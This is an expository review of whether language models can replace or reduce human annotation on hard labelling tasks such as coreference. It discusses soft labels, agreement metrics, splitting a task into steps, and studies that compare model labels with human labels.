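# AI-generated soft labels in place of human annotation for difficult labelling tasks

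## Soft labels, coreference and the work of annotators

Annotators label data for research or for training a model, following a codebook of written rules that define when each label applies. They may mark the names of people in a news report, rate how sarcastic a reply is, or decide whether two phrases refer to the same person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do some of this work. They can also produce a graded judgement or a written reason instead of a bare category, which human annotators seldom write down. Graded labels are called soft labels, and some researchers hope that machine-made ones could reduce human work on tasks that annotators find tiring and disagree about.

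Most annotation still ends in hard labels, which assign each item a single category with no record of doubt. Projects usually settle on one hard label per item, called the reference label or gold label, and score other annotators and models against it. This label may come from an expert, a majority vote or a meeting, and it can be wrong because people produce it too. Zhao, Xue and Min (2023), in *Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, had three trained annotators label each item separately and then discuss their differences until they agreed.

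### Coreference

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same entity or event. Each expression is called a mention, and mentions of the same entity or event form a cluster. Many cases within a single document are easy. In "Mrs. Smith and her husband", for example, "her" refers to Mrs. Smith. But the annotator still needs a rule for the couple, which many codebooks treat as a third entity, separate from the wife and the husband.

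Annotators have less evidence to work with when they judge coreference across documents. *How Good is the Model in Model-in-the-loop Event Coreference Resolution Annotation?* (Ahmed, Nath and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from three articles about the television series *Doctor Who*. In one, a 55-year-old star will "replace" Matt Smith. In another, Smith is "replacing" David Tennant. In the third, Peter Capaldi "takes over" the show and has "stepped into" Smith's shoes. "Replace", "takes over" and "stepped into" form one cluster because they all refer to Capaldi's arrival, while "replacing" is in a separate cluster because it refers to Smith's, even though it shares a verb with "replace".

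Nath, Manafi and colleagues (2024) give a harder case in *Okay, Let's Do This!*. Their sentence is about the trial of two men charged in "rooftop gunplay", at which the court saw video of a Brooklyn woman's "fatal shooting". They count the two phrases as separate events, though a hurried reader would link them, and they don't give a reason. A plausible reason is that the gunplay is the whole exchange of fire and the woman's death is one event within it. A codebook that links only strictly identical events would keep the two separate. Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators nine options, including separate labels for the part-whole relation and "cannot decide".

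Two codebooks can require opposite labels for the same words. Under the rules of OntoNotes, a large general corpus, annotators never link two generic phrases, so two occurrences of "cataract surgery" in a report about a new lens stay unlinked. Cohen, Lanfranchi and colleagues (2017), in *Coreference annotation and resolution in the Colorado Richly Annotated Full Text (CRAFT)*, adopted the OntoNotes rules for 97 biomedical articles but reversed this one, because in medicine "cataract surgery" names a definite concept that researchers want to trace. An annotator or a model therefore cannot tell from knowledge of English alone whether to link such phrases in a given project.

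### Why the work is slow

The number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of mentions, since $n$ mentions make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. ECB+, a standard collection of news articles for event coreference, has 1,780 event mentions in its test portion, or about 1.6 million pairs. Sorting the articles by topic leaves about 100,000 pairs, of which only about 5,000 are true links. Ahmed and colleagues point out that annotators examine several documents at once and often rely on memory. Annotators also cannot treat the decisions as independent. If A is the same event as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, so one wrong link between a cluster of ten mentions and a cluster of twenty creates 200 false pairs.

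Long texts make this worse. Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, annotated three French novels of about 95,000 tokens each (a token is a word or punctuation mark). They marked only mentions of characters, but found 13,178 per novel on average and one chain of 4,932 mentions of the same character. Most pronouns are easy to link, since 95% of them come within seven mentions of the previous reference to the same character. But for 1% of names and noun phrases, the previous reference is more than 1,700 mentions back. A program found the mentions first, and one annotator corrected and linked them. This took about 40 hours per 100,000 tokens, or roughly ten seconds per mention.

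Crowd workers in *ezCoref* (2022), with minimal rules and short passages, annotated 2,530 tokens an hour, nearly the same pace. The match is partly luck because the tasks differ, but 2,500 tokens an hour is a usable rule of thumb for one pass by one person. Much of that time goes to linking mentions. *Mention Annotations Alone Enable Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution* (2022) reports a timed test on 28 medical documents in which full coreference took 1.85 times as long as marking the mentions alone.

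Annotating a whole corpus can take hundreds of hours or more. *InScript* (2017), a collection of short narratives, took about 500 hours, including some processing, to label 12,188 event and 43,946 participant mentions and link them into chains. Because the work was so slow, most stories got only one annotator. A crowdsourced corpus described in *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (2022) had collected about 20 judgements per mention in its finished documents and 7.7 in the rest. At 334,000 judgements a year, players would have needed another nine years to bring the rest up to 20, though the corpus may need fewer than 20, which would shorten the time. Other structured annotation is slow too. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026), which formally models the mental load of such tasks, cites over 600 hours for one set of policy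 documents.

Hiring more people helps less than one might expect, because coreference annotation has often needed experts trained on complex guidelines. *CoRefi* (Bornstein, Cattan and Dagan, 2020) notes this need and presents a tool meant to let crowd workers do the work. Zhao and colleagues screened 56 crowd workers, giving them feedback during the process, and kept six.

### Measuring agreement

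Project teams check whether annotators apply a codebook in the same way by giving some items to two or more of them and comparing the labels. The percentage of matching labels is misleading because some labels match by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a collection in which 95% of utterances are statements. Two annotators who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time.

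Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this with two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions. Suppose two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. If one used "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, chance agreement is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and kappa is $(0.70 - 0.54)/(1 - 0.54)$, or about 0.35. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. On Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for larger groups, the trained annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study reached 0.49, and all three chose different labels on 19% of the pairs.

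Kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That suits coreference poorly, since one person's cluster may differ from another's by a single mention out of fifty. Krippendorff's alpha allows for near misses:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave the same item. $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses the distances, with 0 for identical labels, 1 for opposites and perhaps 0.5 for something in between. Several distances are defensible for clusters, and each can give a different alpha on the same data. In the CRAFT articles alpha was 0.619, just under Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67 for drawing conclusions.

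High agreement would not settle the matter either. Two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio remark.

### Scoring clusters with B-cubed

Comparing one set of clusters with another requires a different kind of score. A common choice is B-cubed, which Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin proposed in 1998. It calculates precision and recall for each mention. Precision is the share of the mention's predicted cluster that is also in its true cluster, and recall is the share of its true cluster that is also in its predicted cluster. Both calculations count the mention itself.

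The four *Doctor Who* mentions are a ("replace"), b ("takes over"), c ("stepped into") and d ("replacing"). The true clusters are {a,b,c} and {d}. A program might instead predict {a,b} and {c,d}.

| Mention | Predicted cluster | True cluster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a,b} | {a,b,c} | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| b | {a,b} | {a,b,c} | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| c | {c,d} | {a,b,c} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| d | {c,d} | {d} | 1/2 | 1/1 |
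| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two averages, which here is $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67) \approx 0.71$. A program that linked nothing would score almost as well on the same four mentions, with precision 1, recall 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. B-cubed gives credit for correctly leaving a mention unlinked, and almost a third of the mentions in ECB+ have no other mention to link to. Other measures weight errors differently. Cohen and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on ten CRAFT articles and got scores from 0.48 to 0.86, depending on the measure.

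### Disagreement as information

All these measures count disagreement as a defect, and a growing group of researchers objects. Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein made the case in 2005, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty in 2015, and Barbara Plank in 2022. Plank used the term "human label variation" for disagreement among careful annotators that reflects real ambiguity or differing views. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) summarises this line of work as holding that the idea that every expression has one identifiable meaning is a convenient idealization, and that a corpus should preserve its annotators' disagreements.

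Annotators can reasonably disagree about coreference. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026) asked three Czech speakers to identify what each of 1,024 expressions referred back to and to explain every choice. In a car review, one annotator took "the vehicle itself" to mean the model in general, while another took it to mean the car the journalist had driven, and both readings are sensible. All three annotators agreed on only 49% of the items, but the researchers had picked items with at least two possible antecedents, so the figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary text.

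Older evidence points the other way. In *Automating Coreference*, Hirschman, Robinson and colleagues (1998) examined their annotators' disagreements and judged only 16% genuine. Most of the rest were typing errors or omissions. Nedoluzhko and colleagues themselves cite an expert review of a crowdsourced corpus that found real ambiguity in about 9% of the mentions. The first figure is a share of disagreements and the second a share of all mentions, but both suggest that much of the variation in coreference data is error.

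So a split vote may reflect two readings, or one reading and a mistake. Written explanations help to distinguish these cases. In one dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues use, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave reasons, then judged whether each label and its reason were valid.

### Three things called soft labels

The oldest kind of soft label is a share of human votes. In an example from Leonardelli and colleagues, four people rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how sarcastic it was to answer "hi" with "hi". They answered 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label is 0.5 for a rating of 1, 0.25 for 2 and 0.25 for 3. On another item, four people rated, from −5 to 5, how close in meaning a question about seeing an alien craft is to one about seeing an alien. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which matches none of their answers. Vote shares preserve the disagreement,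 but with four votes each share can only be a multiple of 0.25.

A model's probabilities can look just like proportions of annotators' votes. A program might give 0.8 to "same event" and 0.2 to "different event", but these numbers come from one system's scoring, not from a count of people. Someone has to test their calibration, either against how often the label is right or against how people's votes divide. One result is somewhat encouraging. Nedoluzhko and colleagues ran five coreference programs over their items before annotation, and all three annotators agreed on 66% of the items where the programs agreed, against 39% where they did not. However, this measures disagreement between programs, which is different from the uncertainty that a single program reports. Many systems discard that uncertainty anyway. Bourgois and Poibeau's system links a mention to its highest-scoring candidate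 unless every score is below 0.5, so a link scored 0.51 ends up looking the same as one scored 0.99.

Nath and colleagues use "soft label" in yet another sense. They had a language model write a rationale explaining why two mentions do or do not corefer, then trained a smaller model to imitate the larger model's internal encoding of that text, a long list of numbers. This target is soft in that it carries more information than a yes or no, but it contains no votes or probabilities, and a rationale can be confidently worded in favour of one side even when the case is evenly balanced. Evidence that vote shares are useful therefore does not apply to rationales.

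### The proposal

Nath and colleagues suggest in closing that using a machine's written reasons as soft labels might reduce people's work on mentally demanding tasks such as coreference. They did not measure workload. In their experiment, the language model received the human answer before it wrote each reason, so annotators had already done the labelling.

It is unclear whether AI-generated soft labels save work once the hours people spend on the codebook, checking and repairs are counted. If an expert must read a page of the model's reasoning and both source articles to find out whether it is right, the model has saved nothing. It is also unclear how to check quality where reference labels are scarce and trained people differ on many items. Some errors will get past any check. A tired annotator's mistakes tend to be scattered, but a model may make a systematic error, which recurs on a particular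 kind of item and does not average out. If it wrongly links "fatal shooting" to "rooftop gunplay" once, it may do so in every report of that kind, and a model trained on its labels could learn the mistake as a rule.

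## Splitting a hard labelling task into parts

A language model can save work by doing only part of an annotation task. Coreference annotation has at least two steps, marking the mentions and then linking them. Different annotators can do each step, and either can be a machine. For the French novels, a program marked the mentions and a person corrected and linked them. In *ezCoref*, a program marked all the noun phrases and crowd workers only grouped them. Their groupings had over 90% agreement with experts' groupings, measured by B-cubed.

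### A formula for the annotator's load

Gandhi and Strubell propose a formula for deciding when a split pays. They use "inferential load" for the mental work of a task, and add up four quantities over its $k$ steps:

$$\text{Load} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( w_c C_j + w_o O_j + w_i I_j + w_r R_j \right)$$

- $C_j$ is the number of new things the annotator has to introduce in step $j$. In coreference, each newly marked mention counts, and so does each new entity.
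- $O_j$ is the output space, the number of different answers the codebook would allow.
- $I_j$ is the input, counted in units such as words or mentions.
- $R_j$ is the rule set: the categories, or the entities found so far, that the annotator has to keep in mind.

The weights $w$ differ between annotators. A person who tires of rereading has a high $w_i$. A language model that reads easily but makes mistakes when many answers are possible has a low $w_i$ and a high $w_o$. Splitting a task is worthwhile if the total load of the steps is no greater than that of the whole task.

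Gandhi and Strubell don't estimate the weights. They argue from earlier studies that most annotators, human or machine, are sensitive to the output space. For the first term, they cite a 2018 study of clinical text by Wei and colleagues, in which the number of entities affected annotation time more than the number of words did. The formula can help a project compare two designs, but it can't predict how many hours annotation will take.

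### Counting the options in coreference

Suppose a passage of 30 words contains ten mentions of four entities. Any run of consecutive words could be a mention, and 30 words contain 465 such runs. An annotator can mark or skip each one, which gives $2^{465}$ possible markings, a number with 140 digits. There are also 34,105 ways to group ten mentions into four entities. If the annotator marks and groups the mentions in one step, the output space is the product, $34{,}105 \times 2^{465}$.

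When the task is split, the marking step still has $2^{465}$ possible answers, but the linking step goes through the mentions one at a time. The first mention has to start a new entity, so it has one option. The second can join the first or start a new entity, so it has two, and the tenth has ten. The linking step therefore has $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ options in total, and the output space of the split task is $2^{465} + 55$. The other terms change much less. The annotator introduces ten mentions and four entities either way. The input grows from 30 units to 40, because each mention comes up a second time, and the rule set grows from 4 to 45.

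Gandhi and Strubell get 55 by adding up the options across ten linking decisions, which have from one to ten options each, so the total measures how many options the annotator weighs along the way. Multiplying them would give $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible sequences of answers, many of which produce the same grouping. Adding is a reasonable way to model linking, but it makes the comparison favour splitting, because an annotator who does the whole task alone presumably also works through the text mention by mention and never chooses among 34,105 groupings. The input term also favours splitting, because it counts one unit per linking decision, though people often have to reread a sentence or two to see what "it" refers to.

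A bigger gap is that the formula doesn't account for how hard each choice is. Deciding whether "her" refers to Mrs. Smith counts the same as deciding whether the "fatal shooting" is the same event as the "rooftop gunplay" if each is a choice between two options. Gandhi and Strubell list category ambiguity among the factors they leave out. This matters a lot for cases that divide trained annotators, because splitting the task doesn't make the difficult choice any easier.

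Short lists are also useful because a model can plausibly give a probability to each of ten options, which would be hopeless for 34,105 groupings.

### Timed tests with people

The earlier figure that full coreference takes 1.85 times as long as marking mentions comes from *Annotating Mentions Alone Enables Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution* (Gandhi, Field and Strubell, 2022). After 45 minutes of training, seven annotators each marked only the mentions in four medical notes and did full coreference on four. Marking mentions took 476 seconds on average, and full coreference took 881. The ratio was about 1.5 for 200-word notes and 2.0 for 800-word notes. On ten case notes from a child welfare department, it was 1.95.

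This compares a whole task with half of it, so it doesn't show that two separate passes beat one combined pass. The saving came from skipping the linking step, and the researchers had evidence that skipping it would lose little accuracy. When they adapted a coreference model trained on OntoNotes to medical notes, retraining everything except its linking component raised F1 from 39.1 to 56.4, and retraining that component as well raised it only to 56.7. The model mostly lacked information about which phrases count as mentions in a medical note.

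Gandhi and colleagues then held annotator time equal and compared labelling full coreference in half of the training documents with labelling only the mentions in all of them. They adapted one program from OntoNotes to the medical notes and another from the medical notes to the child welfare notes.

| F1 measure | Medical, full coreference on half | Medical, mentions on all | Child welfare, full coreference on half | Child welfare, mentions on all |
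|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| LEA | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| B-cubed | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| CEAF | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The averages rose by 7 and 14 points, but the average overstates the medical improvement. MUC and LEA, which score links, both fell sharply on the medical data. B-cubed and CEAF also give credit for mentions that correctly stand alone. OntoNotes doesn't mark such mentions, so a program first trained on it tends to drop them, and training on mentions corrects this. The child welfare result is sounder because all four measures rose, and a gain of 10 points remained when the researchers left out mentions that stand alone. Labelling full coreference in all the child welfare training notes took about twice as long but still did better, with an average of 0.64.

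Aralikatte and Søgaard (2019), in *Model-based annotation of coreference*, came closer to testing a split. They asked crowd workers to say what the pronouns in Wikipedia texts referred to. In one version the workers highlighted the answer in the text, and in the other they picked it from a list of entities that the researchers had already extracted from the articles' links. The list made the work faster. On article summaries, it also raised the share of exact matches between two annotators from 0.50 to 0.70. Part of that increase arose because the list prevented mismatches in which two people highlighted different words for the same person. On F1, which gives credit for partial matches, agreement rose only from 0.65 to 0.74. On a second set of texts, which included questions and answers, F1 agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.67.

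### The step a language model does well

Le and Ritter (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?*, tested language models on the linking step. They put brackets around every mention in a text, with a blank after each one, and asked the model to fill in cluster numbers. On OntoNotes, GPT-4's average across three F1 measures, including B-cubed, was 88.4 when human annotators had identified the mentions and 62.9 when an older rule-based program had.

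InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, was much worse at finding mentions than at linking them. When the researchers asked it to list the mentions itself, it reached an F1 of 46.5, against 76.6 for the rule-based program, and it found only 19% of the common noun phrases. It also made mistakes in linking. In a news story about Bill Clinton, it correctly linked the verb "claims" to "allegations of infidelity", but it also linked "an affair with her" to the allegations, which confuses an accusation with the thing alleged.

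The 88.4 score probably overstates GPT-4's performance. OntoNotes leaves out mentions that stand alone, so the human brackets already excluded every phrase with nothing to link to. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, also read Le and Ritter's code and found that it dropped outputs in which the model had altered the text while copying it. In their own tests of the method, counting such outputs lowered the score from about 89 to 59.

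Gan and colleagues eliminated the copying errors by asking for one cluster number at a time, much as in the worked example above. With this method, a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) that they had trained for the task scored 94.9 on OntoNotes and between 76.4 and 87.8 on three other collections, again with the mentions supplied.

Newer evidence is less favourable. To produce cluster labels for sign-language transcripts, *What's the Point?* (2026) used rules to find the mentions and a language model to group them. Because the model had the text but not the video, its labels were noisy where only the signing made the reference clear, particularly in longer documents. Chinese speakers often leave pronouns out, and *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what the missing ones refer to. Linking whole chains was the hardest of its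 three settings. GPT-4.1-mini linked very few mentions, with a recall of 2.48%, and models built for step-by-step reasoning were often too cautious. Good results on English news therefore may not carry over to other kinds of text.

### Too many steps

Each extra step makes someone reread something. Gandhi and Strubell illustrate this with the task of finding names and sorting them into types such as person or place. In one sensible split, a person clicks once on each name and chooses its type, then a program works out where the name begins and ends. In their related work, such a program needed only 100 to 200 example sentences.

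A bad split turns the choice of type into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this a person?" With 40 names and 10 types, the annotator faces 400 questions. The rule set for that step grows from 10 to 800, because each question has two possible answers, and the choice of type is no easier than before. Gandhi and Strubell did not test this case. They cite work on GLiNER2, a small program for extracting information, in which running a classifier once per category took more computing and gave worse results than handling all the categories in one pass. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who got better results from a language model by asking for one type of name at a time. Because these results differ, a project has to test this kind of split on its own annotators.

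Splitting coreference annotation into a question about every pair of mentions is a mistake. Ten mentions make 45 pairs, so the annotator answers 45 questions instead of making ten linking decisions, and the answers can contradict each other. *ezCoref* rejects this approach as too slow and has workers group mentions into clusters instead.

Splitting a task also lets errors in one step carry into the next. If the first annotator misses a mention, later annotators can't link it, and GPT-4's drop from 88.4 to 62.9 shows how much a weak first step can lower the result.

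### Assigning steps under a budget

This is why Gandhi and Strubell advise giving the step that introduces new entities to the strongest annotator. They also describe how to assign all the steps. Experts first label a small sample, and the project team scores every available annotator, human or machine, on every step. The team then sets a minimum score for each step and picks the cheapest annotator that reaches it.

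Suppose that marking the mentions in a corpus requires a score of 0.85. An expert would score 0.95 for $1,000 and a prompted language model would score 0.60 for $20, so the expert does the marking. If the same model scores 0.88 on linking for $30, the model does the linking. A trained program that marks mentions well could replace the expert. Bourgois and Poibeau had one with an F1 of 92 and judged it good enough to automate the marking.

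If the total exceeds the budget, the project can have a strong annotator label part of the data and train a cheaper one on the result. The strong annotator is then the teacher and the cheap one the student. The procedure chooses the combination with the highest total quality that the budget allows:

$$\max \sum_i \left[ \sum_j x_{ij} Q_{ij} + \sum_{j,k} y_{ijk} Q_{ik} \right]$$

$Q_{ij}$ is the score of annotator $j$ on step $i$. $x_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ does step $i$ directly and 0 otherwise. $y_{ijk}$ is 1 if student $j$ does step $i$ after learning from teacher $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each step gets exactly one of these arrangements.

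The formula looks optimistic in two ways. Its second term uses the teacher's score, $Q_{ik}$, which assumes that the student will do equally well. A project should check that assumption before relying on it. The formula also adds up quality across steps, even though a poor first step limits everything after it. The minimum scores guard against the worst combinations only if someone sets them sensibly.

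The costs also exclude the hours people spend checking the finished labels. Gandhi and Strubell say it is still an open question how much splitting a task can reduce that work.

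## Testing the model against human annotators

Gandhi and Strubell's procedure requires the project team to choose a minimum score for each step. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no established rule for deciding whether a score such as an F1 of 0.6 is enough to justify replacing people. That score may be respectable on a task where careful annotators disagree and poor on an easy one. A better standard is how often human annotators agree with each other on the same items. If two annotators match on 70% of the items, a model that matches each of them on about 70% agrees with them as well as another annotator would.

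A project can test the model in a pilot before using it to replace annotators. Several people independently label a sample of items, and the model labels the same items from the same codebook. The team then compares model-human agreement with human-human agreement. People who discuss difficult cases first will agree more, but they will also have information that the model lacks. If they settle on a rule, the team should add it to the codebook before the model starts labelling.

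### Sorting uses of "they"

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared 73 people with more than 40 model configurations (each a model plus a way of prompting it) on a narrow coreference task. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, no particular person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person (as in "our lawyer and their trainees"). The models labelled 174 comments, and each person labelled 48. Hartmann also labelled the comments and agreed with a colleague at a kappa of 0.83.

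| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7% |
| Best model (Kimi K3 with web search) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people with a background in English language | 86.2% |
| Seven local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| 20 people kept after screening, average | 78.5% |
| Crowd workers who reported no such background, average | 69.0% |
| Crowd workers who reported a background in English language, average | 68.5% |

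One person scored higher than every model, but labelled only 48 comments. The best of the models that Hartmann rescored got 89.9% on the same comments. The crowd workers were easy to beat. Hartmann discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 who had reported a language background, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. The students cost $69 per 100 labels and are closer to the assistants a research project would hire, but there were only seven.

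A more important limit is that Hartmann had removed every comment whose pronoun was fully ambiguous. Each remaining comment had an answer that a reader could find, sometimes only by opening the discussion thread. The study is good evidence that models can handle such cases, but it provides no evidence about items on which careful readers disagree, where a soft label would be most useful.

The evidence on ambiguous pronouns is less encouraging. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested models on nearly identical sentences built from templates, some clear and some ambiguous. According to Hartmann's summary, a model could do well at resolving the clear pronouns or at spotting the ambiguous ones, but not both at once. When asked what a pronoun referred to, the models picked an answer even if the text didn't settle it, whereas people naturally answer differently when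 a sentence is ambiguous. Hartmann therefore recommends having the model first judge whether an item is ambiguous, then choose a category in a separate step.

Zhao's team saw the same tendency in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They gave it pairs of events, each in a sentence that made sense on its own, and no worked examples. They found that it beat crowd workers by a large margin and came close to trained annotators, and concluded that untrained crowd workers were no longer a viable source of good labels. But GPT-4 was overconfident and often forced a decision, even though "cannot decide" was an option. The trained annotators were also a modest benchmark, since their own kappa was 0.49.

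A model with high overall accuracy can still do poorly on rare cases. In Hartmann's study, Kimi K3 labelled every plural "they" correctly and did worst on uses that referred to one specific person. Because most uses in ordinary text are plural, Hartmann estimated that the model would be 98.6% accurate there, compared with 92.3% for the screened group of people. A linguist studying the rare use would learn little from the 98.6% figure. A pilot should include extra examples of rare categories and score each category separately.

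### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent", meaning that, given the same codebook, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and both have trouble with the same texts. The researchers see little reason to prefer human labels on quality alone.

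The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each. They labelled all the texts themselves without discussing them. Thirteen models also labelled the texts, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

Agreement among the researchers ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers averaged 0.28 and the same models between 0.29 and 0.44. These models agreed more with the researchers where the researchers agreed more with each other, although even there the lowest model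 average, 0.47, was well below the researchers' 0.61.

To find out whether the same texts caused trouble, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one researcher at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the third researcher on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they split. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. The measure for this was Gini impurity:

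$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. The value is 0 when all 13 give the same answer, 0.14 when one differs and almost 0.5 when they split seven to six. It averaged 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they were not.

A group of 165 crowd workers also labelled 20 texts per study. They disagreed more on the same difficult texts, but agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

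This is useful evidence that when a model disagrees with a person, the model often hasn't simply made a mistake. It doesn't establish that the labels are equally good. People and models may both misread a convoluted text that has only one sensible meaning, and they may share a prejudice, like Artstein and Poesio's two witnesses. Matching people also means little on tasks where people barely agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more than they did, because they skipped training, practice rounds and discussion. With only 100 texts per study, changing a few labels can change alpha a lot, especially in the four studies where fewer than 14% of the answers were yes.

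They reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, which may have produced wording that suits models. However, they found similar results for three studies with original, more detailed codebooks.

Halterman and Keith (2026) report less favourable findings. Nakamura and colleagues cite them as showing that models can struggle to follow political science codebooks that define complex concepts in the researchers' own terms, and that rare concepts may be especially hard. Nakamura's team included one such concept, the treatment of climate change as a security threat, but one case is not enough to test this. Agreement scores can also miss a failure to follow the codebook, because a model that ignores a definition can still score well if the word's everyday meaning gives the same label on most items.

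To check whether a model follows the annotation rules, the test can include items that most readers would label differently from the rules. For coreference, a team using the OntoNotes rules could include several pairs of generic phrases, such as two mentions of "cataract surgery", which most readers would link but the rules leave unlinked. A model that links them is relying on its general sense of the language instead of the rules.

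### Revising the codebook

Hartmann's codebook accidentally contained a trap of this kind. One rule was to label "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone" or "no one", but another classed statements that apply to all members of a group as generic. The models tended to follow the explicit rule about "they", while many people applied the general rule and lost points. Accepting these people's answers would have raised the screened group's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%. But their comments showed Hartmann that the categories were inconsistent, which a model's labels would not reveal if it simply followed the bad rule. Hartmann then revised the categories.

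Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for one of their tasks, deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same three people and 13 models then labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

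The human gain is probably overstated. The researchers had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so some of their improvement may come from familiarity. The models presumably carried nothing over from earlier runs, so familiarity can't explain their gains. But rules written with particular texts in mind may work less well on others. A team should therefore test each revision on new items.

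Models use written annotation guidelines to some extent. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had two models mark errors in machine-written summaries of data such as weather forecasts. Removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt lowered F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising the instructions until making them clearer no longer resolves disagreements. Revising further can do harm. For example, a rule that labels every unclear case "no" would raise agreement among people and models, but the labels would no longer measure what the researcher meant to study. The rule would also erase the variation in human labels that soft labels are supposed to record.

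### Whole documents

Most of these tasks involve one short decision at a time, but in whole-document coreference a program must find the mentions and track clusters over thousands of words. The broadest evidence on coreference comes from CRAC, a yearly competition in which teams run programs on the same collections of annotated text. The 2026 round covered 27 collections in 19 languages. The organisers score each program by averaging three F1 measures, including B-cubed, across all the collections.

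Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, and Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report these scores:

| Program | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised coreference program | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best language model trained for the task | 62.96 | 74.32 |
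| Best language model with only a prompt and examples | 61.74 | 46.19 |
| Organisers' baseline program | 56.01 | 54.54 |

The collections changed between the two years, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the best language model went from 13 points behind the best specialised program to less than three. In 2026 it came third overall, behind two versions of the same specialised program. This result largely supports the organisers' 2025 warning against dismissing language models. They had noted that the leading program had benefited from years of tuning on these collections, and the language models from only a few months.

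The low score for prompting alone in 2026 comes from a single team, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, a model released in October 2025. Its system did not try to restore omitted pronouns, which some of the collections include. The 2025 entry used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither result shows what the strongest current models could do with a good prompt.

*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau, 2026) describes the winning language model, built on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The team trained it on all the collections together to teach it the task, then separately on each one to teach it the local codebook. The model annotates a few sentences at a time, with part of the text it has already annotated as context. Before each step, a program renumbers the entities in that context, which stops the model from reusing the number of an entity outside it. The team also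 had the model tag only the main word of each mention. In trials with a much smaller version of Gemma, this gave the largest gain, from 51.4 to 54.4.

Tagging main words suits the competition because the official score counts a mention as found if its main word is right. When the organisers required the exact phrase, the winning model's score fell from 74.32 to 41.83. A project that needs whole phrases would have to recover them in another step.

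The training also used human labels from every collection. A project with a new codebook starts without such labels, so it can't expect a score of 74.32 until people have annotated a lot of data.

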